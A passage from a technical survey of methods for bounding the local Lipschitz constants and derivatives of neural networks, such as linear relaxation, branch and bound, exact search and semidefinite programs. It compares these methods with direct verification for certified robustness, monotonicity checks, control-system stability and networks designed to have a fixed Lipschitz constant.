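The running times on MNIST depend more on the implementations. RecurJac was over 20 times as fast as linear relaxation on the fully connected network. On the convolutional network, RecurJac took 115 seconds and linear relaxation took 8, because RecurJac's implementation doesn't support convolutions and Shi and colleagues had to rewrite the network with large dense matrices.

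A bound can be much smaller than RecurJac's and still be far too large. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, a bound of 1.05 million allows a class score to change by about 10,500 when every input changes by 0.01. Adding two convolutional layers multiplied the CIFAR-10 bound by 56, but we can't tell how much of the increase came from a steeper network and how much from a looser bound. There are no exact values for these networks, and the paper doesn't report gradients at sampled points, which would give a lower limit.

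At 30 seconds per image, bounding all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about three and a half days on the single graphics card that Shi and colleagues used. The time grows with depth. On the artificial data, the method took 2 seconds at depth 2, 9 at depth 4 and 22 at depth 8, because each extra layer adds passes and lengthens the existing ones. In 2022, the method was still hard to apply to residual networks that have tens of convolutional layers and classify full-size photographs.

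### Where the excess comes from

The earlier examples showed two sources of error. Linear relaxation treats each neuron separately, which gave a bound of 10.5 instead of 10 for the output weights $(2,3)$. It also treats the slopes as independent of the input and of each other, which gave a bound of 2 instead of 1 for the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

Both kinds of error affect later steps of the calculation. If a pre-activation interval is too wide, a stable neuron may appear unstable. Take the running example on the box of radius 0.25 around $(2,0.3)$, where the exact constant is 3. Linear bounds prove that $q_1$ stays below $-0.35$, but interval bounds allow it to reach 0.15. With interval bounds, the program therefore treats the slope $d$ as unknown. The slope of the other ReLU is known to be 1 in both cases, so with $r=2d$ between 0 and 2 the Jacobian becomes

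$$J_1=(2,\;3r-1),\qquad \|J_1\|_\infty\le2+5=7.$$

An upper limit that is 0.5 too high for one neuron has more than doubled the Lipschitz bound.

An unknown slope also widens the intervals for the Jacobian entries in the layers before it. The chords around a product enclose an area of $\tfrac12(U-L)^2$, so doubling the interval's width quadruples this area and allows more error. This repeats at every layer of a deep network, and a larger input box makes more neurons unstable from the start. Both effects are consistent with how quickly the bounds grew at depth 8 and radius 0.2, though the experiments don't measure how much each source of error contributes.

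### Branch and bound

If more computing time is available, a program can tighten the bound by splitting the problem into cases. Shi and colleagues choose an unstable neuron and consider separately the inputs that switch it off and those that switch it on. Its slope is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the product containing that slope needs no relaxation. The program bounds both cases and adds them to a pool, then repeatedly takes out the cases with the highest bounds and splits them again. The final bound is the highest in the pool, and it is sound whenever the user stops.

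Take the running example with output weights $(2,3)$ and split on the ReLU of $p_2$, whose slope is $s$. The entries of the hidden-layer Jacobian are $a=3+r$ and $b=3-r$, with $r$ between 0 and 2. The two cases are

$$s=0:\quad J_1=(a,\;a),\qquad \|J_1\|_\infty=6+2r\le10,$$
$$s=1:\quad J_1=(a+b,\;a-2b)=(6,\;3r-3),\qquad \|J_1\|_\infty\le6+3=9.$$

The larger bound is 10, so one split has brought the result down from 10.5 to the exact constant.

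In a network with thousands of unstable neurons, the choice of neuron matters. The program estimates how much room the chords leave around each neuron's product, using the area

$$\tfrac12(U-L)^2,$$

where $L$ and $U$ bound the Jacobian entry that multiplies the neuron's slope. It then multiplies the area by the neuron's coefficient in the current linear bound and splits the neuron with the highest score. This favours neurons that have both a loose relaxation and a large effect on the result.

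As written, the formula gives every neuron in the last hidden layer a score of zero, because the Jacobian entries there are the fixed output weights, which makes $L=U$. But the slopes of these neurons may still be unknown, and splitting the neurons can help. In the example, the ReLU on $q_1$ has a score of zero, yet splitting it first gives bounds of 9 and 10 and thus also the exact constant.

Branch and bound helps most when each pass is fast and the network has few unstable neurons. On the fully connected MNIST network, it lowered the average bound from 688 to 397 in about 52 seconds per image, so the single-pass bound was at least 73 per cent too high on average. On the convolutional MNIST network, 60 seconds of splitting lowered the bound only from 5,473 to 5,459. A single pass on that network took 8 seconds, so the program had time for only a few rounds of splitting among about 9,000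 neurons. Shi and colleagues skipped branch and bound on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet to save time.

LipBaB also splits cases, but on the fully connected MNIST network its bound after about a minute was 948. Linear relaxation gave a tighter bound after 5 seconds without splitting. When the bounds for each case are looser, a search has to split many more cases before the highest bound falls.

Splitting can stop above the exact constant before time runs out. At radius 0.05 in the earlier table, branch and bound stopped after 14 of its 60 seconds with 15.82, while the exact constant is 15.71. This is probably because some cases contain no inputs. When the program splits a neuron, it leaves the ranges of the other neurons unchanged. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, splitting both neurons produces a case where both are on. No input satisfies this, but the case's bound of 2 stays in the pool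 and becomes the final result.

### Exact search

An exact method has to discard such empty cases. LipMIP does this by including the original network in an integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each unstable neuron. It works for ReLU networks and for the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. On the width-64 network, it took 8 seconds at radius 0.01 and 404 seconds at 0.05, but didn't finish within 1,000 seconds at 0.1.

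LipBaB tracks which inputs belong to each case. It works for any $\ell_p$ norm, but it is also limited to ReLU networks. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends it to any network made of continuous piecewise linear functions. These functions include max-pooling and MaxMin, an activation that sorts its inputs in pairs and is common in networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant.

ExLipBaB always splits an unstable neuron in the earliest layer that has one. All earlier layers are linear on the current set of inputs, so the condition that the neuron is on is a linear inequality in the input. The program adds this inequality to those from earlier splits and drops the case if no input satisfies them all. Once a case has no unstable neurons, the network is linear on it, and its exact Lipschitz constant there is the norm of one matrix. For the other cases, interval arithmetic on the Jacobian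 gives an upper bound.

Splittgerber trained small networks on public datasets and computed their Euclidean constants over the whole input space. In the table, "9–16–16–1" means 9 inputs, two hidden layers of 16 neurons and one output.

| Network | Activation | Exact constant | Time | LipSDP | Layer product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 9–16–16–1 | ReLU | 11.21 | 21 s | 11.22 | 14.27 |
| Abalone, 9–16–16–1 | MaxMin | 4.49 | 358 s | 8.83 | 10.41 |
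| Wine, 11–12–12–1 | ReLU | 1.74 | 37 s | 1.84 | 5.86 |
| Wine, 11–24–24–1 | MaxMin | 4.23 | 377 s | 4.70 | 6.10 |
| Bike sharing, 13–20–16–8–3 | ReLU | 10,802 | 11 h | 5,895, not valid | 30,848 |

The search did not finish within 12 hours on the larger wine network with ReLU, or within 24 hours on the bike-sharing network with MaxMin. So when the region is the whole input space, the practical limit is a few dozen hidden neurons, and it varies a lot between datasets. For example, the abalone network has more neurons than the smaller wine network, but with ReLU its constant took less time to compute.

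A smaller input region makes exact search much faster. For the larger wine network with MaxMin, restricting every input to between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ reduced the time from over 6 minutes to 5 seconds and the Lipschitz constant from 4.23 to 3.32. With limits of $-0.4$ and $0.4$, the search took 136 seconds and gave a constant of 4.12.

These experiments also show that sampling can badly underestimate the Lipschitz constant. Splittgerber evaluated gradients at five million grid points to give the search a starting lower bound. The largest gradient norm was 1.677 on the small wine network with ReLU, close to the exact constant of 1.74, but on the larger one with MaxMin it was 1.629, less than 40 per cent of the exact constant.

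### Semidefinite bounds

Fazlyab and colleagues introduced LipSDP in 2019. It bounds the Euclidean constant without computing a Jacobian. Take two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$, and suppose that the input to some ReLU changes by $\Delta z_i$ and its output by $\Delta h_i$. The slope of a ReLU is never below 0 or above 1, so the output change lies between zero and the input change, which means that

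$$\Delta h_i\,(\Delta z_i-\Delta h_i)\ge0.$$

LipSDP gives each neuron a non-negative weight $\lambda_i$ and looks for the smallest $L$ such that

$$L^2\|\Delta x\|_2^2-\|\Delta y\|_2^2\;\ge\;\sum_i\lambda_i\,\Delta h_i\,(\Delta z_i-\Delta h_i)$$

for every choice of $\Delta x$ and $\Delta h$, where $\Delta y$ is the resulting change in the output. For any real pair of inputs, the right-hand side is at least zero. The left-hand side is then also at least zero, so the output changes by at most $L$ times the change in input. Finding the weights is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues.

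This method handles all layers together, so it can take into account that their worst directions don't line up. On the abalone network with ReLU, it came within 0.1 per cent of the exact constant. But it still lets each neuron's slope vary independently, so it returns 2 for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, as linear relaxation does.

LipSDP's main drawback is that it is slow, because one large matrix covers the whole network. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, doubling the width from 32 to 64 raised its running time from 11 seconds to 103, and at width 128 it returned no result within 1,000 seconds.

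LipSDP has several variants, and the one called "network" can return values too low to be upper bounds. On the small wine network with ReLU, it returned 1.30, although gradients at sampled points reached 1.677. The 1.84 in the table comes from the "neuron" variant. On the bike-sharing network, the "network" variant again returned less than the exact constant, and the other variants did not converge. Shi and colleagues don't name the variant they ran, so their figure of 27.27 is weaker evidence.

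*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) reduces the computation and gives bounds for a specific input region. It breaks the large matrix condition into a sequence of small ones, roughly one per layer, so the running time grows linearly with depth. A faster variant replaces each small optimisation problem with a formula, but its bounds are somewhat looser.

Xu and Sivaranjani make the bound local by replacing the slope range $[0,1]$ with a narrower one for each neuron. In the running example, $p_2=x_1-2x_2$ has a gradient of Euclidean length 2.24, so on a ball of radius 0.25 around $(2,0.3)$ it stays within 0.56 of its central value, 1.4. It is therefore positive throughout the ball, and its ReLU has slope 1 there. They report that, for very small regions, their bounds approach the norm of the Jacobian at the centre. Their method covers feedforward networks and Euclidean balls.

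*Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) also uses semidefinite programming for a local problem, but its "local Lipschitz constant" is the largest distance between the output at a fixed centre and the output anywhere in a Euclidean ball, without dividing by the distance between the inputs. The formulation covers networks with one hidden layer.

The semidefinite programming bound from Ebihara and colleagues comes with a test that can confirm the bound is exact, which the other upper bounds lack. Every semidefinite program has a companion problem, called its dual. If the matrix that solves the dual satisfies a rank condition, they can conclude that the bound is exact and find the input that attains it. The program becomes intractable with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first build a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input.

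### Converting between norms

Comparing these methods with auto_LiRPA's $\ell_\infty$ bounds requires a conversion. Suppose a network has $d$ inputs and $m$ outputs, and $J$ is its Jacobian at some point. Each row of $J$ has $d$ entries, so its $\ell_1$ norm is at most $\sqrt d$ times its Euclidean length. In the other direction, an output vector with $m$ entries has a Euclidean length of at most $\sqrt m$ times its largest entry. This gives

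$$\|J\|_\infty\le\sqrt d\,\|J\|_2,\qquad \|J\|_2\le\sqrt m\,\|J\|_\infty .$$

The same reasoning gives the other factors in the table, where the norm applies to both input and output.

| From a bound in | To a bound in | Multiply by | MNIST, 784 inputs and 10 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ | $\sqrt d$ | 28 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\sqrt m$ | 3.2 |
| $\ell_1$ | $\ell_\infty$ | $d$ | 784 |
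| $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | $m$ | 10 |
| $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | $\sqrt m$ | 3.2 |
| $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\sqrt d$ | 28 |

The converted bound is always valid, but how loose it is depends on the gradient. In the running example, the steepest gradient is $(2,5)$, with Euclidean length 5.39. Multiplying by $\sqrt2$ gives 7.62, a little above the exact $\ell_\infty$ constant of 7. If only one input affected the output, the Euclidean length would already equal the exact constant, and the converted bound would be $\sqrt2$ times too large.

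For the small networks with 16 inputs, Shi and colleagues had to multiply LipSDP's results by 4, so the 21.49 at width 32 comes from a Euclidean bound of about 5.37. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 inputs, the factor would be about 55. They include the LipSDP figures for reference only, because LipSDP was not designed for the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

The user also has to convert the region. A bound on a box of radius $\varepsilon$ also holds on the Euclidean ball of radius $\varepsilon$, which fits inside the box. But a ball that contains the box needs radius $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. To get an $\ell_\infty$ bound on a CIFAR-10 box from a method such as ECLipsE-Gen-Local, a user would therefore have to use a ball with 55 times the radius and then multiply the result by 55.

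The published figures for ExLipBaB aren't directly comparable with Shi and colleagues' 2022 figures either. Splittgerber used the Euclidean norm, mostly computed constants over the whole input space, and ran the search on a CPU, while Shi and colleagues used $\ell_\infty$ norms, small boxes and GPUs. But ExLipBaB also accepts boxes and the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so on networks with a few dozen neurons it could supply exact constants for checking auto_LiRPA's bounds on the same region.

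## What are the bounds used for, and when does another method do better?

A local Lipschitz bound can prove that no small change to an input alters a classifier's label, but bounding the classifier's scores directly usually proves this in more cases. Derivative bounds are more useful for properties that output bounds don't express, such as whether the output always rises with a given input.

### From a Lipschitz bound to a certified radius

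Suppose a classifier gives each class a score, and class $y$ has the highest score at the input $x_0$. Write $g_j=f_y-f_j$ for its lead over a rival class $j$, and let $L_j$ be a Lipschitz bound for $g_j$ on the ball of radius $R$ around $x_0$. Every $x$ in the ball then satisfies

$$g_j(x)\;\ge\;g_j(x_0)-L_j\,\|x-x_0\|,$$

so the lead stays positive as long as the distance is less than $g_j(x_0)/L_j$. The label can't change if this holds for every rival, which gives the certified radius

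$$r=\min\Bigl\{R,\;\min_{j\ne y}\frac{g_j(x_0)}{L_j}\Bigr\}.$$

Zhang and colleagues use this formula, which they credit to earlier work.

The limit $R$ is necessary because $L_j$ bounds slopes only inside the ball. In the running example, the output is 3.7 at $(2,0.3)$, and the Lipschitz constant is 3 on the box of radius 0.25 around that point. Suppose we want to prove that the output stays below 6. Dividing the margin of 2.3 by 3 would give a radius of 0.77, but at $(2.7,1)$, only 0.7 away, the output is 6.4. The bound of 3 therefore certifies a radius of only 0.25.

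A larger $R$ raises this limit but usually also raises $L_j$, so a user has to try several values.

Bounding the difference between two scores directly, as $L_j$ does, can also give a tighter result than bounding the whole network. With a bound $L$ for the whole network in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, each score can change at a rate of up to $L$, so the difference can change at a rate of up to $2L$. For the scores $10x$ and $9x$, this gives a bound of 20, although their difference is $x$, which has Lipschitz constant 1.

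Zhang and colleagues also found a way to use less pessimistic constants near the centre. On the way from $x_0$ to $x$, a point at distance $t$ lies in the ball of radius $t$, so the slope there is at most that ball's constant $L(t)$. This gives

$$|g(x)-g(x_0)|\;\le\;\int_0^{r}L(t)\,dt\qquad\text{for }\|x-x_0\|\le r.$$

The program divides the distance into 30 slices and uses the constant at the outer edge of each slice, so the sum is never too small.

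Around $(2,0.3)$, the exact constant of the running example is 3 up to a radius of about 0.37 and 7 beyond it. A single constant certifies that the output stays above 0 within a radius of $3.7/7\approx0.53$, while the integral certifies this within 0.74. The integral doesn't help around $(2,1)$, because that point lies on a kink and even the smallest box around it has constant 7.

### Bounding the output directly

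The direct method computes a lower bound on $g_j$ over the region and checks whether it is positive. In the running example, the region is the box of radius 1 around $(2,1)$ and the property to verify is that the output is above 0. The output at the centre is 5 and the exact Lipschitz constant is 7, so the Lipschitz method certifies a radius of $5/7\approx0.71$. CROWN's lower bound on the output over the box is 1, so the direct method certifies the full radius of 1.

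On larger boxes the gap widens. With the optimised lower slope of 0.5 for $p_2$, CROWN gives

$$f\;\ge\;p_1+\tfrac12p_2\;=\;1.5\,x_1\;\ge\;3-1.5\,r$$

on the box of radius $r$, which is positive for every $r$ below 2. This is the best possible result, because the output is 0 at $(0,0)$, exactly 2 away.

The Lipschitz certificate allows for the steepest possible fall over the whole distance. If we lower both inputs together from the centre, the output falls at rate 7 only for the first third of a unit, and then at rate 1. A tighter Lipschitz bound can't help, because 7 is already the exact constant.

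If both calculations were exact, the direct method would never certify a smaller radius, since

$$\min_{\|x-x_0\|\le r}g(x)\;\ge\;g(x_0)-L\,r.$$

With relaxations, this can fail. Consider

$$g(x)=3-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2)$$

around the origin. On a box of radius $r$, the upper lines for the two ReLUs are $\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)+r$ and $\tfrac12(x_1+2x_2)+\tfrac32r$, so CROWN gives

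$$g\;\ge\;3-x_1-\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac52r\;\ge\;3-4r,$$

which certifies radii below 0.75. Optimising the slopes changes nothing, because this bound uses only upper lines.

For the Lipschitz bound, let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the slopes of the two ReLUs. Apart from its sign, the gradient is $(\delta_1+\delta_2,\;2\delta_2-\delta_1)$. The second entry lies in $[-1,2]$, and the chord for its absolute value gives

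$$\|J\|_\infty\;\le\;(\delta_1+\delta_2)+\tfrac13(2\delta_2-\delta_1)+\tfrac43\;\le\;\tfrac{11}3 .$$

The Lipschitz method therefore certifies $9/11\approx0.82$, which is more than 0.75. The true radius is 1.

The direct bound does worse here because the upper lines lie above the ReLUs even at the centre. At the centre, where $g=3$, CROWN proves only $g\ge3-2.5r$. The Lipschitz certificate starts from the exact value at the centre and has errors only in the slope.

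Both certificates are sound, so a user can keep the larger radius. The derivative calculation already needs pre-activation bounds from the original network, so computing the direct bound as well takes only one more backward pass from the output.

### What published comparisons show

In *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) doubt that local Lipschitz bounds offer any advantage for certified robustness. They point out that other ways of bounding a network locally can be more accurate with a similar amount of computation.

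Zhang and colleagues compared certified radii from two Lipschitz methods, Fast-Lip and RecurJac. The networks classify handwritten digits and have 1,024 neurons per layer. Some had adversarial training, which uses images altered by up to 0.3 per pixel to mislead the network. The table gives the average certified $\ell_\infty$ radius over 100 images, against the class with the second-highest score.

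| Network | Training | Fast-Lip | RecurJac |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | ordinary | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| 3 layers | adversarial | 0.096 | 0.116 |
| 4 layers | ordinary | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| 4 layers | adversarial | 0.042 | 0.074 |

Tighter derivative bounds produce larger certificates, and the gain was greatest, at 74 per cent, on the deeper network with adversarial training. But the radii on the adversarially trained networks are still well below 0.3. The results can't show how much of this gap comes from real weaknesses in the networks and how much from loose bounds.

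Both methods in the table use derivatives, so these figures don't show how Lipschitz certificates compare with direct ones. The experiments by Shi and colleagues don't either, because they measure how tight Lipschitz bounds are and test monotonicity but don't compare certified radii.

Their average bound of about 1.05 million on the larger CIFAR-10 network is too large for a useful certificate. Doubling it covers the difference between two scores, and a lead of 10 would then certify a radius of about 0.000005. That is far less than the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, which is about 0.004 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

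### Guarantees for pairs of inputs

A Lipschitz bound also guarantees that any two similar inputs in the region have similar outputs, which an output range can't guarantee. In the running example, two inputs in the box that differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate have outputs at most 0.7 apart.

A Lipschitz bound limits the difference between two outputs to an amount that shrinks to zero with the distance between the inputs. Running CROWN on two copies of the network and subtracting their outputs doesn't give this guarantee, because CROWN relaxes the ReLUs in each copy separately. For a single ReLU on $[-3,3]$, the upper line $0.5t+1.5$ is 1.5 above the best lower line, $0.5t$, so this method allows a difference of 1.5 even when the two inputs are identical.

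### Signs of derivatives

Derivative bounds can prove that the output always rises with a given input if both bounds are positive, as the interval $[1,3]$ did for $x_1$ in the running example. The interval $[-1,5]$ for $x_2$ doesn't prove that the output always rises or always falls, and no other method could prove either, because the derivative takes both signs.

Shi and colleagues used this test on the Adult dataset, in which a network predicts from census data whether a person has a high income. For each of the first 100 people in the test set, they varied one feature, such as age, between its lowest and highest values in the dataset and kept the others fixed. They then bounded the derivative of the high-income output with respect to that feature. If the lower bound was positive, they counted the prediction as provably rising with the feature for that person.

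| Feature | RecurJac | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Years of education | 55% | 58% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Hours worked per week | 95% | 98% |

Neither method proved for any person or feature that the prediction always falls. The improvement over RecurJac is between 3 and 8 people out of 100. For age, the remaining 60 per cent could include both people whose prediction falls at some ages and people for whom the bounds were too loose. Shi and colleagues expect a larger gap between the methods on larger networks.

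If a network has separate scores for high and low income, this test should bound the derivative of their difference, because the predicted probability depends on that difference. If both scores rise but the low-income score rises faster, the probability of a high income falls.

Knowing the sign of a partial derivative can also make direct verification easier. The output of the running example rises with $x_1$, so its minimum over the box must lie on the edge $x_1=1$. That leaves only $x_2$ to search, and the minimum is 1.5 at $(1,0.5)$.

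### Regions without stationary points

A stationary point is an input at which the gradient is zero. A box contains no stationary point if the bounds on at least one partial derivative exclude zero. In the running example, the bounds are $[1,3]$, so the box contains no stationary point, and the lowest and highest outputs must lie on its boundary.

Zhang and colleagues measured how far such a guarantee extends in networks with 2 to 10 layers. They used 500 images of the digit 1 and bounded the gradient of the score for that digit. For the two-layer network, they proved that no stationary points exist anywhere. For the deeper networks, the average radius of the guarantee fell steadily as they added layers.

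They interpret this as a sign that the worst possible alteration of an image is harder to find in a deeper network. Looser bounds would produce the same trend, though, because RecurJac's intervals widen with depth, and a wider interval is more likely to include zero even if the true derivative is never zero.

### Stability of control systems

The same kind of sign test can prove that a control system is stable. Suppose the state of a machine changes according to $\dot x=g(x)$, where $g$ includes the effect of a neural-network controller. One way to prove stability is to find a function $V$, called a Lyapunov function, that is positive everywhere except at the target state and decreases as the machine moves:

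$$\nabla V(x)^\top g(x)<0 .$$

The left-hand side is the rate of change of $V$ along the motion. If $V$ is a neural network, bounding this rate requires bounds on the gradient of $V$; bounds on its output are not enough. The auto_LiRPA developers added derivative bounds for more activations in December 2025 for this application.

The expression is zero at the target, so no bound can show that it is negative on a region that contains the target. A proof therefore has to handle a small neighbourhood of the target separately.

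### Making influential neurons linear

All these applications work better when fewer neurons in the network need relaxation. Linearity grafting, introduced in 2022, replaces some ReLUs with straight lines $\gamma t+\omega$, which need no relaxation. Further training sets each line's slope $\gamma$ and intercept $\omega$. The original method replaced the ReLUs of neurons that were often unstable but had little effect on the output.

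Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, instead choose unstable neurons with a large effect. They score each neuron by multiplying the width of its pre-activation interval by the size of its weight to a neuron in the next layer:

$$\text{score}=\max\;|w|\,(u-l).$$

The maximum is taken over a sample of training images and the neurons already selected in the next layer, so the selection runs from the last hidden layer back to the first. In each earlier layer, the method takes the highest-scoring 15 per cent from the 80 per cent of neurons that are most often unstable. It fills the rest of the quota with the neurons that are unstable on the most images.

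In the running example, $q_1$ has a pre-activation interval of width 6 and an output weight of 2, so its score is 12. The score of $p_2$ is 6. Replacing the ReLU on $q_1$ with a line of slope 0.4, the starting value that Han and Kim use, lowers the exact Lipschitz constant from 7 to 3.6. Doing the same to $p_2$ lowers it only to 6.4. Replacing the ReLU on $q_1$ also lowers the network's output at the centre from 5 to 3.8, so the network needs further training.

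Han and Kim tested the method on CIFAR-10 and measured verified accuracy, the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network predicts the correct label under any change of up to $2/255$ per pixel value. They used α,β-CROWN, a direct verifier, rather than certificates from the Lipschitz constants.

| Training of the small convolutional network | Local Lipschitz constant | Ordinary accuracy | Verified accuracy |
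|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 65.95 | 80.1% | 36.7% |
| Training on interval bounds | 20.82 | 61.5% | 49.5% |
| Grafting the highest-scoring neurons | 16.63 | 71.1% | 52.0% |
| Grafting the lowest-scoring neurons | 17.49 | 71.9% | 51.7% |

Grafting raised verified accuracy by 15 percentage points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 9. But the last two rows are almost the same, so choosing neurons by score explains little of the improvement. The grafted networks also had a penalty on unstable neurons, and Han and Kim removed small weights, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

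On a larger CIFAR-10 network, without these additions, the new selection method reached a verified accuracy of 46.2 per cent, compared with 35.3 for the original grafting method and 1.5 for adversarial training alone. On handwritten digits, when each grafting method used its own penalty for unstable neurons, the new one did worse, with 81.8 per cent against 95.3 for the original. Two recent methods that train directly on certified bounds still did better on the small CIFAR-10 network, reaching 57.0 and 58.3 per cent, but they took about 184 minutes to train, compared with 39 for grafting without the penalty.

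The method's theory is weaker than its experiments. Han and Kim claim that grafting a line of slope at most 1 onto an unstable ReLU never increases the local Lipschitz constant. Their proof wrongly treats the width of the output interval divided by $2\varepsilon$ as the Lipschitz constant. The claim fails for the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which has constant 1. Replacing its second ReLU with a line of slope 0.4 gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+0.4x$, which has constant 1.4. If the constants in the table also come from interval widths, they measure the range of the outputs and are not Lipschitz bounds.

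### Networks with a constant fixed by design

All the methods so far analyse a network after training or change it to make the analysis easier. Another option is to build each layer so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, which makes the constant of the whole network at most 1 too. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

- add a penalty to the training loss that pushes the weight matrices towards orthogonal ones, though this enforces the limit only approximately;
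- compute each weight matrix from unrestricted parameters with a formula that always gives a norm of at most 1;
- use an optimiser that moves only among orthogonal matrices.

For a network with Euclidean constant $L$, the certified radius is

$$r=\frac{f_y(x_0)-\max_{j\ne y}f_j(x_0)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

When the score vector changes, the difference between two scores changes by at most $\sqrt2$ times the length of that change. Computing the certificate takes one ordinary run of the network, while local bounds take about 30 seconds per image on the larger CIFAR-10 network. The constant is global, so there is no limit $R$.

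A large lead guarantees little robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is small. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 photograph on which an ordinary 56-layer network had a lead of 10.2, but the lead fell to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. For the same photograph, a network with constant 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24. A Euclidean ball of that radius contains a box of radius $0.24/\sqrt{3072}\approx0.0043$, which allows each pixel value to change by slightly more than one brightness step.

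A fixed constant is also useful outside classification. Brau and colleagues cite a simulation of analogue audio circuits in which neural networks represent the nonlinear components. The simulation solves each time step by applying a map repeatedly, which is guaranteed to converge if the map's Lipschitz constant is below 1. With a constant of 0.5, for example, ten repetitions reduce the error by a factor of at least 1,024. Building the limit into the network ensures convergence without a separate check for each input.

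Limiting each weight matrix to Euclidean norm at most 1 restricts what a ReLU network can learn. For example, the absolute value $|x|$ has Lipschitz constant 1 and equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The two weight matrices each have norm $\sqrt2$, and scaling both down to norm 1 gives $|x|/2$. Activations that sort their inputs avoid this problem, and so do suitable skip connections, which let ReLU networks of constant 1 approximate any single-output function of constant 1 on a bounded region.

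Training also has to produce large leads, because even a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has small certified radii if its leads are small. Loss functions that favour large radii lower accuracy on unaltered images. More data raises certified accuracy, but slowly. One study that Brau and colleagues cite found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 per cent. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, since ordinary attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

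Fazlyab and colleagues take a less restrictive approach. They leave the layers unconstrained and add a term to the training loss that rewards a large certified radius, using global Lipschitz bounds on the score differences. Their bound relies on the fact that a ReLU equals $t/2$ plus a remainder, $|t|/2$, whose constant is only $\tfrac12$. For one hidden layer this gives

$$L\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\|W_2W_1\|+\tfrac12\,\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\| .$$

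The first term accounts for how the two layers align, so the bound is never larger than the layer product. For the function $g$ above, it gives $\tfrac12\cdot3+\tfrac12\cdot6=4.5$, compared with 6 from the layer product, 3.67 from linear relaxation and an exact constant of 3. Training requires recomputing the bound after every weight update, and a global bound like this one needs only one calculation per step instead of one per image.
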